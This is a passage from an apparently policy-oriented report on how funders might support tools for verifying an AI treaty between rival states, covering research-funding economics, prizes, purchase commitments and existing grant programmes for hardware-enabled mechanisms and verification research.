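Using US survey data on wages, Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that higher federal research spending significantly raised the pay of scientific staff, especially physicists and aeronautical engineers. He concluded that the usual estimates of how well research policy works could be 30 to 50 per cent too high. On that basis, a programme that seemed to deliver $1 of research would have delivered between 67 and 77 cents' worth.

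The study used data from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). Mining and civil engineers, who did little defence work, got no such raise. This makes it more likely that defence money caused the increases, because a general boom in engineering would have raised their pay too.

Higher pay can also make crowding out look like crowding in. Suppose a company spends its $10 million research budget on 50 engineers at $200,000 each. A government programme pushes up pay by 10 per cent, and the company cuts its staff to 48. It now spends $10.56 million, which is 5.6 per cent more, for 4 per cent less research. This may be one reason why David and colleagues found so little crowding out in studies of whole industries and countries, where changes in pay are combined with changes in the amount of research.

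How much extra work a grant buys depends on how quickly people can enter the field. If a 1 per cent rise in pay brings in e per cent more work, then roughly e/(1 + e) of any extra spending buys more work and the rest goes on higher pay. The share that buys more work is a third when e is 0.5 and 80 per cent when e is 4.

For AI verification, e probably varies a lot by job. A project that needs a good network engineer can hire from a huge industry, and a $1 million grant won't change what that industry pays. But few people know both how AI chips work and how a state might tamper with them. If several funders expanded at once, they could end up paying more for the same few people, and AI companies would be bidding for them too.

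*Defensive Hiring*, an economic study of the United States from 1929 to 2020, argues that established companies sometimes recruit researchers partly to make them more expensive for potential rivals. There is no evidence that AI companies do this to people who work on verification. But a well-paid job at an AI company takes a specialist away from an inspection project whatever the company's motive.

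A grant can add to what the market pays for by funding training instead of projects. Training is slower, but it increases the number of trained people instead of moving existing ones between projects. *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists* (Dugoua 2025) quotes the economist Paul Romer's complaint that US policymakers had subsidised companies' demand for scientists without asking whether universities would produce more of them. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (Romer 2001) examines the choice between subsidising that demand and subsidising the supply of scientists.

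Inspection research also needs steady money. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) finds that when the US military cut its support for university research in the 1970s, universities produced fewer PhDs and many young scientists moved to industry. In the most affected areas of technology, science-based defence patents rose at first, then declined for a long time. A funder that looked only at the first few years might have thought the cut had worked. Inspection research is vulnerable in the same way because few private employers would pay its specialists to continue it.

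### Drawing private money in

The evidence on defence research is the most encouraging and, at first sight, the most relevant, because defence equipment also has few private buyers. *The intellectual spoils of war?* (Van Reenen, Steinwender and Moretti, 2023) studied industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual firms in France. It found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led to 5 to 6 per cent more privately funded research. Because governments may favour industries that are about to grow anyway, the study used predicted changes in defence research, which depend less on an industry's prospects.

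That percentage can't simply be applied to a tiny field. Suppose a technology gets $200 million a year from the market and $5 million in grants. Raising the grants by 10 per cent costs $500,000. If private spending then rose by 5 per cent, it would grow by $10 million, or $20 for every extra dollar of grants. Such a large response isn't credible, and the estimate comes from places where public research budgets are much bigger.

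Newer work suggests that private research spending takes years to rise in response to public spending. In *The impact of public defence R&D spending on private R&D spending*, Kraemer, Tomasone and Calò found no clear effect in the first years after an increase in defence research. Private research then grew and peaked around the ninth year. In the EU countries they studied, the total increase approached two dollars for each public dollar. The effect was stronger in more innovative countries. They acknowledge that more work may be needed to rule out other explanations.

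The delay is similar in medicine. David and colleagues describe a study of the US drug industry that found 1 per cent more public basic research led to about half a per cent more private research after six to eight years.

In *Crowding-Out Innovation*, Atanassov and Nanda reach the opposite conclusion about defence. They found that companies did less research after unexpected increases in defence spending, especially if they depended on outside finance. They argue that the government borrowed money that investors would otherwise have lent to companies. Both findings could be true, since a firm may benefit from a research contract while the borrowing that pays for it hurts everyone else. Grants for AI verification are far too small to raise companies' borrowing costs.

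*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) estimates that non-defence government research in the United States has returned 140 to 210 per cent since the Second World War. This is a good reason to think public research is worthwhile in general, but only weak evidence about any particular grant, because the average includes grants that added a lot and grants that added nothing.

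David and colleagues list four conditions that make public money more likely to add to private research than to displace it: the public sector employs a small share of the researchers, more people can enter the field quickly, the money comes mainly as grants instead of contracts, and the private return on research falls only slowly as companies do more of it. The first condition clearly holds for zero-knowledge proofs. Companies do so little research on inspection tools that there is hardly any for a grant to displace or attract, and the main danger is that the grant would bid up researchers' pay.

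### What is the next dollar worth?

A funder also has to compare a grant for a technology that already has commercial funding with a grant for one that doesn't. A simple formula helps. All its figures are invented.

Let S be what the market spends on a method each year, in millions of dollars, and let t be the transfer fraction, the share of that spending that also advances AI verification. Let G be the grants aimed directly at verification. Suppose the resulting progress is worth

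w · ln(tS + G),

where w is how much the method matters and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm makes every doubling of useful spending worth the same amount, so going from $5 million to $10 million helps as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. The value of the next million dollars is then about w/(tS + G).

Take a method with $200 million of market spending, a transfer fraction of 5 per cent and no grants. The market's useful contribution is $10 million, so the next million dollars is worth w/10. An inspection method that lives on $5 million of grants and has no market gets w/5 from the next million, which is twice as much. The answer depends heavily on t:

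| Transfer fraction | Useful market spending | Value of the next $1 million | Compared with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1 million | w | 5 times as much |
| 2.5% | $5 million | w/5 | The same |
| 5% | $10 million | w/10 | Half as much |
| 50% | $100 million | w/100 | A twentieth |
| 100% | $200 million | w/200 | A fortieth |

A large market alone therefore doesn't rule out a grant. If only half a per cent of the spending on the market-funded method helps with AI verification, that method is more neglected than inspection, even though its market is 40 times the size of the inspection budget.

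The table assumes that both methods matter equally. At a transfer fraction of 5 per cent, the next dollar should go to the market-funded method if it matters more than twice as much as inspection. If it matters three times as much, the funder should give it $5 million, at which point the next dollar is worth the same spent on either method. At a transfer fraction of 100 per cent, the funder should give it money only if it matters more than 40 times as much as inspection.

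Inspection's advantage shrinks as the grant grows. A $5 million grant doubles useful spending on inspection, which is worth 0.69w. The same grant raises useful spending on the other method from $10 million to $15 million, which is worth 0.41w. The ratio between the two gains is about 1.7, down from 2.

The formula also covers crowding in and crowding out. If each grant dollar attracts m dollars of market spending, the useful total rises by 1 + tm dollars, where t is the transfer fraction and m is negative if grants displace market spending. If each public dollar attracted two private ones, as in the European defence results, the private money would add only ten cents of useful work at a transfer fraction of 5 per cent. A funder that cites the private money its grants attracted should therefore say what that money paid for.

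The transfer fraction also applies to displaced money. In the prover company example, the grant displaced 70 cents per dollar. If that money would have gone to a prover that inspectors could use, the grant added only 30 cents of useful work per dollar. If it would have gone to ordinary blockchain engineering, with a transfer fraction of 5 per cent, the loss is only 3.5 cents per dollar.

Higher pay can also change the ranking. If 10 per cent of a grant for the market-funded method went to higher salaries, inspection would still be the better choice unless more than 55 per cent of its grant went to higher salaries too. That could happen if a funder tried to expand a very small field too quickly.

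### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each method as useful on its own, but a verification regime may need several to work at once. Suppose country B needs both a proof of which model answered and a record showing that nothing else ran. If the proof has a 90 per cent chance of working and the record has a 20 per cent chance, the chance that both work is 18 per cent. Raising the record's chance by ten points increases the combined chance to 27 per cent, while raising the proof's by ten points increases it only to 20 per cent. In that case, the weaker method deserves more money than the formula gives it.

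Some work is also worth nothing until it is finished. A grant that covers half the engineering for a network tap may buy a device nobody can use. It can therefore be better to fund one project to completion than to give a little to each of five.

A grant's value depends partly on timing, because commercial spending continues without it. In the example, a $5 million grant to the market-funded method buys what the market would have supplied in another six months. Getting that work six months sooner may be very valuable if governments are about to sign an agreement, and nearly worthless if they are ten years away from one. But commercial customers may leave, as PC customers left SGX, and then the $10 million a year stops.

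The transfer fraction is the hardest number to estimate. The ranking reverses at 2.5 per cent, so if an estimate of 5 per cent is twice the true value, the money could go to the wrong place. The fraction also changes over time. Blockchain spending on fast hash-based proofs probably carried over much better than spending on launching another rollup.

Finally, the logarithm is misleading near zero. If a method has no funding, the next dollar appears infinitely valuable, so even a terrible idea looks like the best investment. A funder still has to judge whether the method could work.

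### Changing what the market pays for

A grant adds directly to funding for verification, but a funder can also try to raise the transfer fraction, the share of commercial spending that benefits verification. In a market of $200 million a year, raising that fraction from 5 to 6 per cent does as much for verification as $2 million a year in grants. If a technology has no market, there is no commercial spending to influence, so the funder has to create a buyer.

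Benchmarks are probably the cheapest way for a funder to steer companies' work. The Ethereum Foundation's public scoreboard and ten-second target got companies to spend their own money on a goal the Foundation had chosen. A similar scoreboard for AI providers could count only proofs that hide the weights and cover every token of a reply. Teams might neglect anything the scoreboard doesn't measure, so it would have to include security from the start.

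A funder who offers a prize pays only for success and doesn't have to guess who will succeed. In 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross a desert course. No vehicle got further than eight miles, and DARPA kept its money. The next year it offered $2 million, and five vehicles finished.

But a prize doesn't help a team that can't afford to compete. If ten equally good teams compete for $5 million, each wins $500,000 on average, so a team that would have to spend $1 million to compete needs some other reason to enter. The early grants Howell studied helped cash-strapped companies most, and those companies would find it hardest to wait for a prize. A prize can also reward work that would have happened anyway. If a funder had offered one for a practical proof of a large model's answer, Anthropic might have won it with FlashProve, which it had already decided to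 build.

Security is hard to reward with prizes because nobody can observe that a device has no flaws. A funder can pay people who break a tap, but a state that finds a way to break it has good reason to keep the method secret. An unclaimed bounty is therefore better evidence that the tap is secure against ordinary criminals than that it is secure against country A.

### Promising to buy

With an advance purchase commitment, a funder promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, at a fixed price, if it meets a specification. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion this way for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers received a higher price for some doses in return for selling the rest at a low price. Suitable vaccines were already close to completion, so the promise probably did more to get factories built than to start new research.

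The taps described earlier show when this makes sense. Equipping 100 sites would bring in about $89 million. Suppose a company would keep 30 per cent of that, or about $27 million, as profit before development costs, and that development costs $15 million. If there is only a 20 per cent chance of a treaty, the expected profit before development costs is about $5 million, which is less than the $15 million needed, so the company won't start. If a funder guarantees the purchases and the company thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of building a tap that passes the tests, the expected profit before development costs is about $19 million, so it will start.

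The guarantee would leave the funder with taps for 100 sites and possibly no treaty to use them in. It would be better to promise $3 million each for only the first ten sites. The company's expected profit would then be about $17 million, still enough to cover development, and the funder would spend at most $30 million. A $15 million development grant would cost even less, provided the funder can pick a competent company and supervise it. The commitment is worth the extra cost mainly when the funder can't do that.

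The company also has to believe the promise, so a government that might change its mind after an election could put the money in a separate account first. The specification would have to say who tests the tap, and the tests would ideally involve experts from both countries.

### Conditions on what governments buy

Governments already spend a lot on computers and research, so they can change what suppliers build by changing what they ask for. How they ask makes a big difference. The US Air Force used to make very specific requests of small companies, such as "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials", according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*. After 2018 it also ran open competitions in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need.

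Howell and three colleagues compared winners and losers in both kinds of competition. Winning an open award made the military more likely to adopt a company's technology and increased the company's patents and its chance of getting venture capital. Winning a conventional award had no measurable effect on any of these. NBER reports that the open competitions attracted younger companies with fewer defence contracts, but openness also helped companies that entered both kinds.

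An agency buying verification tools probably shouldn't copy the open competitions completely. They had an advantage partly because companies could develop one product for both the military and private customers. Companies that can propose anything will probably propose tools for their existing customers, who rarely need protection from the building's owner. The agency could let companies choose the method but specify the threat model, for example by accepting any device that still gives correct readings after the host's engineers have had a month alone with it.

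Governments can also attach conditions to ordinary purchases. Suppose a government's orders earn a server maker $100 million a year in profit, and a tamper-evident activity log would cost $20 million to design. The maker will add the log if it would otherwise lose the orders. Once it has paid for the design, it may put the log in every server it sells, as NVIDIA includes confidential computing in chips whose owners never switch it on. A small buyer doesn't have this leverage, since a chip maker with more orders than it can fill could sell to someone else.

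A philanthropic funder that buys no servers can still set conditions on its grants, such as an open licence and publication of failed tests. When US university researchers lost federal money, some moved to private funders, and NBER reports that they then published less and took out more patents. Private funders often wanted to own the results. Conditions that keep research open matter for a tool that two rival states both have to inspect, because secrecy about its design could make the research useless.

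## What do verification funders support now, and what rules have been proposed?

The largest published set of grants for AI verification seems to be a 2024 round worth $4.1 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists nine grants for work on FlexHEGs, the proposed devices that would check whether the data passing between AI chips matches the declared work. The money came from the investor Jaan Tallinn ($2.7 million), the AI-risk nonprofit Future of Life Institute ($1 million) and Blake Borgeson ($400,000).

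About three-quarters of the money was for three companies: Earendil ($1.34 million for two projects), Amodo Design ($1.23 million) and TamperSec ($461,000). The rest was for universities and research nonprofits. Four advisers estimated how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant. The process favours projects that at least one adviser is excited about, which gives unusual ideas a chance.

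The fund warned that some grants might fall through for practical reasons. The Future of Life Institute has probably paid its share, since its *2024 Grants* lists the programme's status as "Funds allocated". Amodo has since published tests of taps and memory wipes, which suggests that it received its money too. Longterm Wiki, a website that compiles grant records, lists another $500,000 from Tallinn in 2024 for the company Saturn Data to build FlexHEG prototypes.

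### Programmes since 2024

Later funders have mostly published what they hoped to support rather than the grants they made. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered an expected $2 million to $10 million for changes to AI hardware or its software that would make it easier to verify how the hardware is used. Longview, which advises donors, wanted location checks accurate to within 100 to 500 km, licences that a chip needs to avoid slowing down, limits on how fast data can leave a machine, power sensors, and tamper-resistant enclosures. The call has closed, but there seems to be no public list of winners.

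The organisers of the AViD workshop offered quick research grants with a deadline of 8 June 2026 (*AViD Workshop 2026*). The topics in *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) cover nearly every technical method, from confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs to power readings and the detection of unreported training. The grant amounts and recipients don't seem to be public.

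Two other programmes pay people to work out what to build. Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* covers a participant's salary, up to a cap, for six months to two years. Participants choose a problem and develop a plan, ideally one that could grow to $10 million or more. Verifying large computing jobs is one of the six problems listed. Joining doesn't guarantee money for the project afterwards. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US nonprofit, pays $10,000 for each project plan it publishes and then helps the author look for funding. Its list of ideas includes FlexHEGs and ways to detect backdoors in AI chips.

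Coefficient Giving funds teams that are ready to start. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* for founders of AI safety organisations describes grants from $200,000 to more than $200 million. A verification company could apply, but so could anyone else working on catastrophic risks from AI.

Government programmes mostly fund subjects related to AI verification. ARIA, a British government research agency, offered £100,000 to £3 million per project in its *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) for tools that help AI agents negotiate securely with each other, and for research on provable guarantees. Some of that research could help inspectors, but they aren't the intended users. The UK AI Security Institute supports research on AI security and safety in general (AI Security Institute, *Grants*). *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that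 the first round of the institute's Alignment Project gave £27 million (about $36 million) for research on making AI systems behave as intended. That is nearly nine times the FlexHEG round.

No public American or Chinese grant programme seems to fund verification of an AI agreement between rival states, though any secret programmes would be missing from this record. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. A government that Amodo doesn't name already pays the team that attacks Lucid Computing's test site.

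| Programme | Date | Money on offer | Public evidence of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG round | 2024 | $4.1 million | Named grants, most of them probably paid |
| Longview's hardware call | 2025 | $2 million to $10 million | No list of winners |
| AViD research grants | June 2026 deadline | Unknown | No list of winners |
| Navigators | June 2026 deadline | Up to two years' salary and research costs | No list of participants |
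| IFP's call | Since January 2026 | $10,000 per published plan | No verification payment on record |
| ARIA's Scaling Trust | March 2026 deadline | £100,000 to £3 million per project | No verification grant on record |

### Where the money goes, by method

Grants with a published amount went almost entirely to devices outside the chip. Several calls for proposals include zero-knowledge proofs and confidential computing, but it isn't clear that any has produced a grant aimed at verifying a treaty. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* includes both technologies as ways to audit and govern AI, and its budget of $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year covers all its subjects. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* is a researcher's request for money to design proofs of how much compute a training run used.

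| Method | Grants with a published amount | Calls that include it |
|---|---|---|
| FlexHEGs and other devices outside the chip | $4.1 million, and perhaps $500,000 for Saturn Data | Longview, AViD, IFP |
| Power sensors and recomputation | An unknown part of Amodo's grant | AViD for both, Longview for sensors |
| Confidential computing and chip security | None on record | Longview, AViD, Foresight |
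| Zero-knowledge proofs | None on record | AViD, Foresight |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | None on record | None on record |

This picture is very incomplete. All nine FlexHEG grants are for "general support", so the public can't tell how much Amodo spent on taps. Companies don't publish what they spend on this work, and think tanks also pay for verification research out of general donations. Longview's range alone leaves the total for 2024 and 2025, including Saturn Data, anywhere between $6.6 million and $14.6 million.

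### What the two main reports want built

Baker and colleagues prioritized research problems that are fairly hard, receive little work relative to their difficulty, and matter a lot for verification. They excluded problems whose solutions governments could easily abuse, such as a better lie detector.

| Approach | What researchers still have to do | What industry contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Publish well-tested designs, check that finished chips match them, and get them into leading AI chips | Steady work on chip security, though arguably not to the standard a treaty needs |
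| Network taps | Decide from the traffic whether a cluster ran only the declared job, and build taps and small jointly guarded clusters | Existing taps, if any prove suitable |
| Power and other sensors | Predict the power that a declared job should use, catch data designed to fool a partial rerun, and build sealed enclosures | Models of how efficiently AI jobs run, which AI companies presumably already have |

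As of early 2025, little or no work was being done on most of these problems. Baker and colleagues explain that security researchers usually assume somebody in the supply chain is honest, an assumption a treaty verifier can't make.

They recommend starting with prototypes and pilots, then having world-class teams attack the designs, then manufacturing them. Elite attackers and chip makers have little time, so it makes sense to bring them only designs that have survived earlier tests. TEE.fail shows why testing late is a problem, since Intel couldn't fix the chips it had already sold.

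The RAND centre that produced the report accepts gifts from Tallinn, Longview and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). A few funders therefore help pay for both the research agenda and the work it recommends. RAND states that its donors have no influence over its findings.

Harack and colleagues focus on simple, single-purpose verification hardware installed in data centres, and on a data centre that both sides have checked and can use for confidential tests. They judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Industry would supply the AI chips that inspectors check, and much of the cryptography is already in everyday use on the internet. Nobody sells the verification hardware or the shared data centre, so governments or donors would presumably have to pay for them.

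The report makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that is right, the verification hardware has to be cheap enough to install at small sites too, and a funder should be wary of a prototype that is only practical in a very large data centre.

### Fund only what no market will build

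The two reports list the work that needs doing, but a funder with $5 million can't pay for all of it. IFP has the clearest rule for choosing. It considers only projects that "address a market failure (or policy gap)", meaning that nobody would otherwise build them, or build them quickly enough. Coefficient Giving likewise prefers projects that other funders and the market neglect.

This rule favours funding treaty-grade taps and jointly guarded test rooms. It works best when applied to particular claims instead of whole technologies. Anthropic and two smaller companies already pay for proofs of which model answered a question, so a grant for the same work might replace their spending. The Manifund proposal also uses zero-knowledge proofs, but few customers want a proof of training compute.

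But markets neglect bad ideas as well as good ones. Governments paid for information barriers for nuclear warheads, which had no private buyers, and there is still no treaty that uses them. Besides neglect, Coefficient Giving requires that a project seem tractable and address a severe harm.

A funder also has to guess what companies will do. In 2024, proving a large model's answer took hours or was impossible, so a donor could reasonably have concluded that no company would solve the problem soon. Anthropic released FlashProve two years later. IFP's phrase "not quickly enough" would still allow a grant in such a case, since getting a tool two years early may be worth paying for, but an applicant could use the same phrase to justify almost any project.

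### Pay to adapt commercial products

Funders could also let customers pay for the product and use a small grant to test whether it would withstand attack by a hostile state. Longview's call comes closest to this approach, although it also invited entirely new designs. Longview prioritized methods that work through firmware updates or additions to existing chips. It also offered to pay people to attack the security features of chips such as the H100, including secure boot (the check that a chip loads only approved firmware), attestation and the memory that holds secret keys, and was particularly interested in flaws that nobody can patch after manufacture.

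Longview thinks these methods are useful mainly against covert cheaters. An ordinary company doesn't need special hardware to keep it honest, while a state that doesn't care about getting caught will probably defeat the hardware.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* argues that rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone their own, which is a serious reason to reject this approach. A small grant can't change which country has legal power over NVIDIA, and it probably can't persuade AMD or Intel to redesign memory encryption that suits their customers.

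However, some adaptations don't need the vendor's agreement. For example, a third party can build a sealed enclosure around an existing server. An attack can also be worth funding even if the vendor ignores the result. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 30 per cent chance that a chip has an unfixable flaw, in which case a government would waste $20 million building an inspection system on it. A test that finds such a flaw half the time would save $3 million on average, so it would be worth funding at $1 million.

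### How commercial progress can mislead funders

Companies pay for measurements as well as products, and they measure what their customers care about. In three years, NVIDIA's confidential computing went from protecting one GPU to 72, and proofs of a model's answers became thousands of times faster. Neither improvement helps B much if A attacks its own servers or runs something else in another rack.

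Part of the difference between these results and those from the handful of tests on network taps comes from who paid for the tests. A funder who overlooks this could easily conclude that the commercial methods are closest to being ready for a treaty.

Expert opinion can mislead in the same way. Many of the computer security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed considered the treaty setting different from the threats they normally work on. An expert who calls a product secure may be right about its use in hospitals and banks but wrong about its use in verifying a treaty.

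*AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which model is running as a testing ground for verification. That is a sensible place to gain experience, but success there would be evidence about an easier problem. A funder should give more weight to one test in which the attackers control the building than to ten benchmarks of speed.

### Back the method nearest to use

*A system overview* argues against keeping many options open, because a field with little time has to make some bets and a shared plan also helps with hiring and fundraising. Its plan is to use network taps now, rerun sampled work in sealed rooms, and switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they become the better choice.

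"Nearest to use" here means closest to being usable between enemies. The design requires equipment that inspectors can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, preferably for less than 1 per cent of the cost of the hardware they monitor. It rules out a treaty that depends on commercial TEEs, although these are already on sale.

It also recommends giving very low priority to processors that both states could trust. Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop methods for checking a finished chip against its design, and IFP invites similar proposals. *A system overview* expresses doubt that this can work on advanced chips. Researchers have shown that a factory can hide a backdoor by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding circuits or changing the layout, and that the backdoor is very hard to find even with an electron microscope. If such backdoors make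 inspection unworkable, grants for it are mostly wasted. The problem is less serious for a small monitoring device, because each side can use its own chip and compare the results.

Funding only one plan can fail completely. This plan needs guards and regular inspections inside each country's data centres. If the governments refuse, the taps will be useless even if they work perfectly in the laboratory. Funders might also stop supporting proofs once everyone considers them the backup, and then the proofs won't be ready when someone needs them.

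The design does make it easier to change verification methods later, because it separates collecting evidence from judging it. Taps would send B the same hashes whether A later reran the work in a sealed room or proved it cryptographically, so switching to proofs wouldn't require new taps. A could also keep old records to re-examine with better software. But somebody would still have to build a prover that connects the bytes on the cable to the model's answer, which adds to the work any AI prover must do. The plan gives no date for this.

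### Spread the money across methods

The case for funding several methods is that none looks good enough alone. *AViD Workshop 2026* predicts that verification will combine hardware, cryptography and outside measurements because they rely on different assumptions and fail in different ways. Baker and colleagues want up to six largely independent layers for the same reason. Amodo calls for "radical optionality" and for many more teams with their own designs. Although the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, Amodo would probably benefit from such a policy, as it has already received one of the field's largest grants.

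A second verification method helps more if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Suppose that taps and power sensors each have a 50 per cent chance of working if A grants access to its data centres, and that there is a 60 per cent chance it will. The chance that at least one works is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45 per cent. If the funder replaces the sensors with a whistleblower programme that has the same 50 per cent chance but needs no access, the chance rises to 65 per cent. The public record shows no grants for whistleblower programmes aimed at verifying an AI treaty. Baker and colleagues consider these programmes relatively simple and ready to start, though nobody knows how well they would work.

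Spreading $5 million over ten methods may also produce ten unfinished prototypes. The two smallest grants in the FlexHEG round were $22,000 and $29,000, neither of which would pay an engineer for a year. Funders could respond by spreading the money in stages, with small grants to test ideas and much larger ones for those that pass. Coefficient Giving's grants for founders work roughly this way, and a team can apply for the next stage after three months if the first is going well.

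A shortage of people limits this approach more than a shortage of money. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (December 2025), Coefficient Giving's staff write that most useful AI safety work has no major project behind it, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance, but very few people can find and check projects for them. Both posts were meant to recruit people, so they may overstate the shortage.

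If only one competent team applies to build taps, a funder's choice of rule has little effect on who gets that funding. Coefficient Giving's incubator tries to create more applicants, but each participant can choose any of its six problems, so it could meet its own goals without producing any new verification teams.
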